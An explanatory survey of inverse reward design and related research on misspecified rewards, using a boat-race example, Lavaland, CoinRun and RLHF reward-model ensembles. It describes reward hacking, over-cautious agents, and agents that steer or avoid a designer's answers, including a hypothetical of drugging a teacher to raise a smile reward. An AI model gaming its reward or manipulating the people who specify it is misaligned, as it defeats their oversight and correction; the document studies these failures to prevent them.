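In the grid world Lavaland, a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The true reward favors reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The designer never thinks of lava and states a reward for a map that is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The robot then goes to test maps that are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava.

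Two conditions gave the robot convenient features that identified each kind of terrain:

- **Side effects.** The robot had a feature for lava, but the design map contained none. Every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the weight in the stated reward carried no information. A literal agent used that weight anyway.
- **Broken correlation.** The robot had two sensors, which agreed about every cell of the design map. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A literal agent that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava if it was closer than the real target.

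In Lavaland's broken-correlation condition, the two sensors correspond to points and winning in the boat race. Their readings always matched on the design map, so a reward based on one sensor was as likely as the same reward based on the other. An agent that planned for the worst case went to a target that both sensors recognised.

The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature for any terrain. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw observations* condition, the researchers produced the stated reward by fitting a linear function to 1,000 labelled examples of these three terrains. In the *classifier* condition, a program labelled every cell as target, dirt or grass, and the reward was based on that label.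 In both conditions, the reward for a lava cell was arbitrary because it depended on how the reward function treated unfamiliar numbers.

The researchers compared the share of runs in which a literal agent and two IRD agents, one for each way of approximating the normalising constant, entered lava. The paper gives the shares only as bar charts. The IRD agents entered lava less often than the literal agent in the conditions with terrain features, and the pattern was much the same with raw observations. All the agents did worse in the classifier condition. The classifier had so many cells to label that there was a good chance it would mistake at least one patch of lava for the target, and this mistake drew the literal agent to the lava. The IRD agents had a harder inference problem because labelling the cells had distorted the features they were reasoning about.

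These results support the claim that an agent can avoid a danger its designer forgot, even when it has no concept of that danger. But the measure counts only entries into lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The charts therefore cannot show how much caution lengthened the robot's routes or how often it led to missed targets.

### What caution costs

An agent that avoids everything its designer failed to consider will also avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a robot that stays away from "a giant pot of gold". In the boat race, a cautious agent working for someone like Wes Copeland would finish with 10 points when it could have had 30.

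On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked why an agent should not simply maximise expected reward. Hadfield-Menell granted that, as far as the robot can tell, lava might as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. He defended worst-case planning as a rough way to include our knowledge that some surprises are catastrophic. Filan pointed out that allowing for extreme outcomes would make no difference if extremely good ones were just as likely, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extremes would have to be bad. In principle, a designer could write this into the prior and then maximise expected reward, much as raising the value of a win to 40 makes the boat finish. Worst-case planning produces similar behaviour without anyone having to specify how bad or how frequent the catastrophes are.

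The defence therefore depends on a factual claim about the deployment environment. It is convincing for a robot that lava would destroy, but less so for a boat in a video game, where the worst outcome is a wasted race. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but that a vacuuming robot needs less caution around an unfamiliar floor pattern. They cite the Lavaland robot as an example of excessive caution.

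Their solution is to let the user choose a point between the two rules:

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × average value over the worst cases

The agent maximises expected reward when λ = 1 and considers only the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent, when λ = 0. In a test, the agent chose whether to replace parts in a factory's ageing machines. Leaving them alone was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The agent never replaced anything at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. With values in between, it gave up a little expected reward and avoided much of the worst losses.

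A sensible reference point can also limit excessive caution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that an agent measured against a demonstrator can safely improve on the demonstration where the posterior gives high confidence that something is good or bad. The agent needs to imitate only where the candidates differ. This would let the boat race faster than it did in practice but still keep it out of the lagoon.

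Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect averaging and worst-case planning through a single formula. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model with a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Researchers often train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the average, taking the minimum, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. The formula covers all of these:

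cautious value = −k × log(average of exp(−value / k))

A large k gives the plain average, and a k close to zero gives the minimum. With equal probabilities for the two candidates and the starting line as the reference point, looping has a cautious value of 13.9 at k = 100, 6.4 at k = 10 and 0.7 at k = 1. Finishing has a cautious value of 10 at every k because both candidates assign it the same value, so the agent switches from looping to finishing when k falls below about 21.

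The disagreement penalty approximates this formula as the average reward minus the variance divided by 2k. The approximation is exact when the possible rewards follow a bell curve, but the boat example has only two candidate rewards. At k = 5, the approximation gives looping a value of −7.5, which is lower than its value under either candidate. Hahami and colleagues warn about this kind of error when k is small.

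The agent still needs a reference point, whatever the value of k. If it measures everything relative to the loop, finishing has an average value of −5. The cautious value can never exceed the average, so the agent loops at every setting of k.

### Penalising uncertain rewards in practice

Several recent methods reduce a reward wherever it seems unreliable, without calculating a posterior over what the designer wants. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five separate estimates of how much reward each action will lead to, and adds ratings from three simulated annotators. The agent divides the average estimate by a number that grows with the disagreement in each group:

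score = average estimate / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the ratings)

In the main test, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a goal worth 10. Three traps along the way pay 4 per visit but count against the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent averaged 4,289.5 trap visits and Singha's agent averaged 274, or 93.6 percent fewer. Three more conservative training methods did no better than the standard one. In a smaller grid, the standard agent made 16.2 trap visits. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them reduced this to 13.5. Dividing by the spread of the estimates alone reduced it to 4, and dividing by both reduced it to about zero.

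The comparison is good evidence that an agent has to use its uncertainty when choosing actions, which the arithmetic of the boat race also suggests. The rest of the result is weaker. Singha programmed one of the annotators to give especially erratic ratings to traps, so the ratings partly revealed where the traps were. The agent's true return in the smaller grid was −4.0, and the standard agent's was −19.8. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal would also score −4.0, from the step penalty alone.

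The formula also has a built-in reference point at zero. Dividing moves a score towards zero, so it lowers only positive scores. With a spread of 15 between the two candidates, looping scores 15/16, or about 0.9, and finishing scores 10, so the agent finishes. If we subtract 40 from every value, finishing scores −30 and looping scores −25/16, or about −1.6, so the agent loops. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes that the average is positive.

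*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalizes unusual answers from language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate many and keep the one a reward model scores highest. With enough answers to choose from, however, this tends to select answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then subtract this network's prediction error, which is larger on unusual answers, from the reward model's score.

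On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing from 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5 percent accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3 percent with fewer answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1 percent. The method also helped on less familiar problems, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better there. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy was 1.7 percent with the reward alone, 11.0 percent with both reward and penalty, and 22.1 percent with the penalty alone. When a reward is bad enough, falling back on familiar behaviour can work better than giving the reward any weight.

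These methods depend on detecting that something is unfamiliar or that several estimates disagree. Hahami and colleagues note that reward models trained together can share the same mistakes, in which case they agree and no penalty applies. Five networks trained on the practice course might all learn to value points, and would then all recommend the loop. An IRD agent keeps "wants winning" as a candidate because the practice course could not have ruled it out, but someone has to include that candidate in the first place.

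*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the list more broadly. It starts with a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving, and counts a reward as plausible if it has a chosen correlation with the stated reward in the situations that policy visits. It also requires every plausible reward to have the same average and spread under the reference policy, which supplies the reference point and scale that the boat race lacked. The agent then maximises its worst-case reward over this set. If the true reward is in the set, this guarantees a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the reference policy, although the bound can be negative.

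In situations that the reference policy never visits, a plausible reward can be arbitrarily low. If a boat's reference policy always finishes and never enters the lagoon, that would rule out the loop altogether. Liu and colleagues recognise that this can make an agent too cautious, and offer a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They tested their methods on simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and watering tomatoes, and on a language model. The worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method that only penalised departures from the reference policy, and the true rewards remained competitive. When the true reward included features that the agent had not seen in training, the restricted version lost some of its advantage. The researchers know of no principled way to choose the correlation, so they searched for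 values and settled on a range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

### Whether an interpreting agent is predictable

Filan raised a different objection on AXRP, asking how predictable an agent would be if it interpreted its reward in the way IRD proposes. He compared the text editor Emacs, which simply displays the letters he types, with Google's search engine, which tries to infer what he means. This often helps but makes the search engine harder to predict. He suggested that predictability is very desirable in AI systems with a large impact.

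Hadfield-Menell answered that a predictable system requires more from its user, who has to provide enough information to pick out one behaviour from all the possible ones. This works for Emacs because it does relatively little, and even Emacs can become unpredictable when someone configures it heavily. For the complicated tasks people want AI to do, he thought that predictable often means "predictably bad".

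CoastRunners supports his answer to some extent, because OpenAI knew the agent's goal exactly and still did not foresee the circling. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing what the environment allows as well as what the agent's goal is. But an interpreting agent is harder to predict in other ways, because its designer would need to know the candidates, the planning rule, the scale and the reference point to predict what it will do on the lagoon course. Changing any one of these can send the boat the other way.

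Hadfield-Menell also replied that designers can restore some predictability through their choice of reference point. They may not be able to foresee what the agent will infer, but they can decide what it does when the inference is inconclusive. If they choose the practice run as the reference point and apply the worst case to whole runs, the boat in the running example will finish the race as long as "wants winning" remains a plausible reading.

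## Asking the person, and the incentive to influence the answer

On the lagoon course, the agent could ask whether the designer wants a high score or a win. If the designer answers truthfully, the agent loops when they want a high score and earns 30, or finishes when they want a win and earns 10. If both preferences are equally likely, it averages 20. Without an answer, an agent that maximises expected reward loops and averages 15, while one that plans for the worst case finishes and gets 10. Asking adds 5 to the expected-reward agent's average and 10 to the worst-case agent's.

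### What makes a question worth asking

Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*:

value of asking = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected reward after that answer) − best expected reward now − cost of asking

*Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a simple procedure. The agent generates a few questions, simulates plausible replies to each, asks the question with the highest value and updates its probabilities. It acts once no question has a positive value. An expected-reward agent following this rule on the lagoon course would ask as long as the penalty for asking were less than 5.

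Asking can help even if the answer might be wrong. Suppose the designer chooses between the rewards "score" and "win" on the lagoon course and makes mistakes at the rate the noisy-rational model predicts for β = 0.2. The agent then averages 19.2, so asking is still worth 4.2.

A question has value only if at least one answer would change what the agent does, so a question about the practice course has no value. If the agent asks whether the boat should finish or drift, the designer will prefer finishing under either reading. Under the noisy-rational model, the answer still gives a little information, because a designer who wants score loses less by choosing "drift" by mistake. But the probability of "wants score" would only move to 47 percent after "finish" or 66 percent after "drift", and the agent would loop in both cases.

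Many methods choose questions by *information gain* instead, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. This can favour different questions. A truthful answer removes the most uncertainty when the two readings are equally likely, but its value is highest, at 6.7, when "wants score" has a probability of one third, because looping and finishing then have the same expected reward.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that choosing questions by information gain can favour ones that are irrelevant to the task. Their assistant estimates the value of a question and asks only if asking is worth more than acting immediately. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth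 as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted first, since a correction gives much the same information as an answer. Similarly, if the designer can easily call the boat back from the lagoon, the learner may not need to ask first.

By its own standard, a strict worst-case planner gains nothing by asking the person whether they want a score or a win. With the starting line as the reference point, it can guarantee 10 by finishing. If it asks, it can still guarantee only 10, because the answer might be "winning". It would therefore not ask if asking carried even a tiny penalty. A planner that minimises its worst regret would ask, because a truthful answer reduces that regret from 10 to zero.

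### Asking which reward is better

The question to ask is obvious when there are only two candidates, but with thousands the agent has to search for a good question. Mindermann and colleagues designed active IRD to do this search, and the designer answers each question by choosing among a few reward functions.

"Active Inverse Reward Design" illustrates the need to ask with the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on her list, a $7 nonstop, but never thinks to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Plain IRD learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight was best. Active IRD can offer her two rewards that both ignore layovers, where one selects a $6 overnight flight and the other selects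 an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice between them shows how she feels about flying overnight.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent draws a pool of possible stated rewards and works out how it would behave in the design environment under each.
2. It starts a question with one reward from the pool and adds more one at a time, each time choosing the reward that most increases the expected information gain.
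3. The designer looks at the behaviour each option produces and picks the best.
4. The agent updates its posterior with the IRD likelihood and returns to the second step.

The agent calculates the information gain by taking its uncertainty about the designer's answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction matters when the agent offers "score" and "win" on the practice course in the boat race. The agent cannot predict the answer at all, but only because the designer has no reason to prefer either. Knowing the true reward would not make the answer any more predictable, so the information gain is zero.

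Active IRD also eases two difficulties with the original method. The agent writes the list of options, so it knows what else the designer could have said, and the normalising constant has only one term per option.

Mindermann and colleagues also tried *feature questions*, in which the agent fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps with a slider. One question can cover hundreds of rewards without making the designer inspect them all. The agent chooses which weights to leave free and can tune the fixed ones to make the answer more informative.

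In their tests, small questions eventually beat plain IRD even when the agent chose them at random. They revealed less than a large set of options in the first round, but after about five rounds they led to less regret in new environments, because they let the designer compare behaviours that were not the best available. Choosing options by information gain improved the results further, and building a question one option at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions. But the experimenters simulated the designer with the same noisy-rational model and β that the agent used to interpret the answers. Real designers may find it harder to say which of two bad behaviours is worse.

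Active IRD also uses only one design environment. If that is the practice course, every reward makes the boat either finish or drift, and finishing ranks first under both readings, so no choice of options there would help the agent decide what to do in the lagoon.

### Asking about another environment

The agent can instead show the designer a different course. In He and Dragan's assisted reward design, the agent looks for environments where the current stated reward may fail. The designer first states a reward for a few environments, and the agent infers a posterior from it. The agent then draws candidate environments from a simulator and estimates how much it would learn from the reward the designer would state in each. It proposes the most informative one, the designer watches the behavior the current reward produces there and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

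If the candidates included both boat courses, the agent would propose the lagoon, and the designer would see the boat loop before deployment instead of after.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car moving into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, it reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most crowded roads. The informative cases sometimes looked easy. In one, the reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles. The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The resulting cars broke the fewest rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road, when the agent had chosen the environments by information gain. In some of the cases that experts rated worst, the car broke none of these rules but came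 uncomfortably close to a collision, so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

The method requires a lot of computation because the agent has to plan under every sampled reward in every candidate environment. It also needs a simulator that can produce the troublesome cases, because the agent cannot propose something like a lagoon if nobody has included one.

When the agent proposes a new environment, the designer can either revise the reward to work in every environment so far or write a separate reward for the new one. Ratner and colleagues use separate rewards in their divide-and-conquer approach. Their agent combines the evidence from all the rewards into a posterior and plans with its average.

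The approach helps more in some settings than in others. In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, it had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of them. With only two, the trade-offs were already easy, and with all five, the designer had to consider everything at once with either method. The approach saved the most time with five environments. With three, seven or nine, the time saved was not statistically significant, but regret was still lower. Ratner and colleagues leave open how to choose a manageable set from a very large number of environments, the problem that assisted reward design addresses.

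*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) requires less from the designer, who only has to compare two runs. The agent samples rewards from its posterior, works out what it would do if each were the true one, and looks for an environment where comparing the resulting runs would be informative. The method needed fewer rounds than earlier ones, and the learned rewards worked better in new environments, but training a policy for each sampled reward can be slow. In a later version, *CRED* (2026), the agent searches for environments using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

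*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends active IRD to environments the agent meets during use. The agent collects several of them into a batch and finds a single set of rewards that would be informative across the batch. The designer picks the best reward for each environment separately, and the agent updates its posterior after every answer. After a fixed number of questions, it carries the posterior over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, either for the worst case or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the sampled rewards.

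In a 12-by-12 grid world, this method found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. Active IRD in a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward completely. When each new batch introduced features that had been absent before, the agent needed about 40 answers. Each question requires one answer per environment, so a single question about a batch of ten environments adds ten to these counts. Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch, but the posterior then failed to settle on any reward, since an option that is best in one environment may be worst in another. While the agent was still unsure, the cautious planner tended to keep the robot near its starting point. As in the original active IRD experiments, a program supplied the answers.

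### Finding the alternatives to ask about

An agent cannot ask about an interpretation of its reward that it has not considered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that would have needed to ask such a question. In the game CoinRun, a character runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

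Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, had an agent generate both readings for itself. After ordinary training, it explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. An algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two reward functions, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". The agent could then show a person a high-scoring image for each function and ask which was correct. With that one answer and some further training, it collected the coin in 71.7 percent of new levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards collected it in 65.4 percent, the standard agent in 59.1 percent, and a simple program that always moved right in 55.5 percent.

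The person's answer established which goal was intended, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so it also lacked some skill. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it produces the two rewards. The algorithm needed to see levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. A boat agent that saw only images of the practice course would have little reason to distinguish points from wins.

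A related approach starts by working out what the person neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. Earlier work had found ways to sort features into those the teacher handled well, those they left underspecified, and those that don't matter. Merker and colleagues use these categories to reset the robot's beliefs before it asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance to the person, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero.

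The robot then shows pairs of movements and asks which one the teacher prefers. Since most of its remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected feature, the most informative pairs differ in that feature. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the teacher to concentrate on that. In simulations, resetting the beliefs improved the robot's reward by an average of 13 percent after five questions, and by up to 30.8 percent. In a study with 12 people, the reset and the explanation each helped, and using both helped more. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in that study, but in simulation a wrong diagnosis sometimes made it throw away good information.

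Directing attention too narrowly caused another problem. When the simulated teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few directed questions and then fell. The answers showed what the teacher thought of that feature but not how to balance it against the others. If an agent told the boat's designer to think only about winning, the agent might learn that the designer likes to win, but not whether the designer would give up 20 points to do so.

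### When the agent can change the answer

These calculations all assume that the agent has no control over how the person responds. In practice, it may be able to choose the wording of a question, the runs it shows or the person it asks. Suppose the agent treats the designer's answer as determining its reward. It then earns 30 if the answer is "score" and 10 if the answer is "winning", so it gains 20 by steering a designer from "winning" to "score".

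| What the agent does on the lagoon course | Expected reward by the agent's own count | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loops without asking | 15 | 15 |
| Asks neutrally and follows the answer | 20 | 20 |
| Steers every designer to say "score", then loops | 30 | 15 |

Steering the answer raises the agent's own count by 10 but lowers the true average by 5. It makes the question useless and leaves the designer who wanted to win with nothing.

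The same agent might also avoid asking. If it could predict that the designer would say "winning", asking would earn it 10. Without asking, it can keep using the average of the two rewards, under which looping is worth 15. It would therefore loop instead of asking, even though it knows what the answer would be.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found both kinds of behaviour in a small simulation. An agent learns whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking its mother or father. A banker gets a reward of 10 for collecting money, a doctor gets 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

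When both parents would say "doctor", the agent went straight for the money without asking. It expected 4.9 by its own count but earned −0.1 by the correct reward, when it could have earned 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and ended with 9.5 instead of 9.9. The detour was worse under both rewards, but the agent took it because only her answer would make "banker" official. When it didn't know what either parent would say, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned only 2.45, because the parents disagreed half the time.

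### A learning process that cannot be influenced

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a good learning process might satisfy. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. Steering designers towards "score" violates this condition, because it moves the average from an even mixture of the two rewards to "score" alone.

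An unriggable process still permits some manipulation. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent is rewarded for a white win or a black win, and also which side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides. Both rewards remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

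The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about them:

P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function and h is the full history of what the agent has done and observed. The probability of reward function R in a given world μ, P(R | μ), must not depend on the agent's actions. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

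An IRD agent can meet this condition if it treats the designer's wish as a fixed fact and interprets the answer correctly. Suppose it pressures the designer into saying "score". Both kinds of designer would have given in, so the answer is equally likely under both readings and the posterior stays at 50:50. The agent can then expect only 15, compared with 20 from a neutral question, so it has a reason to ask neutrally. But this requires a likelihood that accounts for the pressure, and the noisy-rational model includes only the options and their value to the designer. If an agent used this model to update on the answer but correctly predicted that pressure would work, it would again have an incentive to steer the designer's answer.

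Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. For example, the agent could pursue the reward that somebody would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. In the simulation, they fixed the reward as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The agent then stopped asking pointless questions and avoiding awkward ones. When it didn't know what either parent would say, it made the longer trip to the mother and earned 5.0.

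An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An agent that asks one at random and adopts the answer has a valid learning process by this definition, even though it may have asked the liar. The condition also doesn't protect the person from other kinds of manipulation. A commenter on the post describes an agent whose reward is fixed from the start as the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence which reward it learns, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher to make them smile.

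The main drawback of the counterfactual rule is that it is inflexible. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Suppose the boat's designer fixes the reward as the answer they would have given to a plain question before the race. If they then watch the boat circle the lagoon and change their mind, their objection counts only as evidence about that earlier answer. The designer must also define in advance what counts as asking, whom the agent may ask and what counts as an answer, in terms that the agent can apply to the world. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change later.

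## Assumptions about the person who states the reward

The agent needs a model of the person who gave a request or an answer to learn anything from it. In the boat race so far, that model has been correct because the designer behaves exactly as the noisy-rational formula describes. A real designer might be less careful than the agent assumes, have pictured a different course, or have had no better reward to offer.

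Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a general form for such models. They treat what a person does as a choice that roughly maximises the true reward, and they describe it with three ingredients:

- The *choice set* is everything the person could have done.
- The *grounding function* translates each option into robot behaviour, so that a reward function can give it a value.
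- β sets how reliably the person picks a good option, as in the noisy-rational model.

Suppose someone switches a robot off. The choice set has two options, switching the robot off and leaving it alone. Switching it off corresponds to the robot staying still from then on, and leaving it alone corresponds to the robot carrying out its plan. The robot can infer that the person probably preferred it to stay still, and adjust its beliefs about the true reward.

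A stated reward fits the same form. The choice set contains the rewards the designer could have written, and the grounding function maps each reward to the behaviour it would produce in the design environment. The IRD likelihood is therefore one case of reward-rational choice, and an agent that uses it can be wrong about any of the three ingredients.

In every row of the table below, the designer asks for points, and the learner assumes that β is 0.2, that the designer wrote the reward for the lagoon course, and that both "score" and "win" were available. The learner therefore always arrives at 0.89.

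| What is actually true | Correct posterior for "wants score" |
|---|---|
| Everything the learner assumes | 0.89 |
| β is 0.02 | 0.57 |
| The designer saw only the practice course | 0.50 |
| "Score" was the only reward available | 0.50 |
| The designer's training algorithm never finds the loop | 0.50 |

### How reliable the person is

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts the posterior probability of "wants score" from 0.89 to 0.57, but this may not change what the boat does. If a win is worth 10, an agent that maximises expected reward loops whenever that probability is above one third, so it loops in both cases. The change in β can matter under a different prior. If the agent initially believed that nine in ten designers want to win, a request for points would raise the probability of "wants score" to 0.48 with β = 0.2, and the boat would loop. With β = 0.02, the probability would rise only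 to 0.13, and the boat would finish.

β also affects whether the agent bothers to ask. Starting from equal priors, a truthful answer after the request is worth 4.3 to the agent if β is 0.02 and 1.1 if β is 0.2. If β is 1, it is worth about 0.0005, so an agent that trusts its designer too much has almost no reason to check.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows:

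P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × value lost through the mistake)

A designer who wants to win but writes "score" for the lagoon course loses 10. The likelihood of "wants winning" is then at most 0.14 with β = 0.2, and at most 0.00005 with β = 1. Underestimating β has a milder effect. If the person chose the best option, the likelihood of the true reward is at least one divided by the number of options, however low β is, so the agent only takes longer to become confident.

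Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β from a calibration exercise in which people pursue a reward the agent already knows. In simulated grid worlds, four known rewards with five pieces of feedback on each were enough for the agent to do about as well as one that knew the correct β. The researchers also tested seven people, who used controls that made the robot slip. Calibration improved what the agent learned from their demonstrations, but it made little difference when they only had to say which of two runs was better, because they were already good at that.

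Calibrating β cannot always compensate for systematic mistakes. In simulations, it helped with people who gave too little weight to the future, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. The optimists' best-fitting β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the value on another.

These experiments used demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, not stated rewards. The same exercise would work for designers. Researchers could give them a known goal, ask them to write a reward for it, and measure how often the reward serves the goal. Setting β to 0.2 in the running example amounts to assuming that a designer who wants to win would correctly choose "win" over "score" on the lagoon course 88 percent of the time.

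### What the person had in view

If the designer saw only the practice course but the learner assumes they saw the lagoon, the learner reaches 0.89 when it should stay at 0.5. Only a β of zero would correct this, but it would also make the learner ignore everything the designer says.

The learner can also make the opposite mistake, assuming the designer had only the practice course in mind when the designer in fact knew about the lagoon and wanted the boat to use it. The learner then stays at 0.5 when it should reach 0.89.

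Suppose that asking the designer a question lowers the learner's result by 2. A learner that correctly believes the designer saw only the practice course will ask, and will average 18 after the deduction. One that wrongly believes the designer saw the lagoon will expect the answer to gain it less than the deduction, so it will loop and average 15, a loss of 3. A learner that makes the opposite mistake asks an unnecessary question and averages 25.8 instead of 26.8. In this example, then, it is safer to assume that the designer had the less informative course in mind, provided that the deduction for asking is small.

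A learner can also be uncertain about which course the designer had in mind. If it assigns equal probability to both, it can average the likelihoods for the two courses. The request for points then has a likelihood of 0.74 if the designer wants score and 0.31 if they want to win, and the posterior for "wants score" is 0.71. The learner needs some idea of how likely each course is, but it doesn't have to treat a guess about the designer's circumstances as a fact.

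### What else the person could have written

Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent can easily get a choice set wrong when nobody has written it down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the effects of such mistakes. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

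Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from a limited set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. They measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the person's set, so negative regret means the error happened to help. The table gives the average regret, split by whether the person's set included the best demonstration from the two sets combined.

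| The robot's assumed options | Person could give the best demonstration | Person could not |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | 0.04 | Cannot occur |
| Too many | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some added | −0.001 | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most of these errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average in the bottom right comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad options and chose the least bad one, but it was the worst option in the set the robot assumed the person had. The robot therefore inferred the opposite of what the person wanted, concluding in one example that the person liked long routes through lava.

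The numbers in the other column are small because gains and losses cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel when both arrangements are equally likely. Freedman and colleagues prove this for the general case, but they drew their sets at random, and real limitations are unlikely to be so balanced. They also simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The person had to take a long route through lava, and the robot assumed that the person had rejected a route that avoided lava but never reached the goal. The resulting regret was 0.666.

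Similarly, a designer in the boat race may want to win but only be able to write "score". A learner that assumes β = 1 and that "win" was also available will then assign more than 99.99 percent probability to the designer wanting score.

Researchers disagree about whether to overestimate or underestimate the options a person had. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person had many, partly because this makes the disastrous combination less likely. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. In its example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person tries to keep the cup upright but can't avoid spilling most of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have carried it perfectly will infer that they wanted to spill it. If the robot compares the demonstration only with similar or clumsier movements, it can infer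 that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if people always choose their best option, a robot that overestimates how many options a person had can become certain of the wrong reward, while a robot that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. Freedman and colleagues found that robots that assumed too few options were overconfident on average. This doesn't contradict the proof, because their robots used the noisy-rational model, which allows for imperfect choices.

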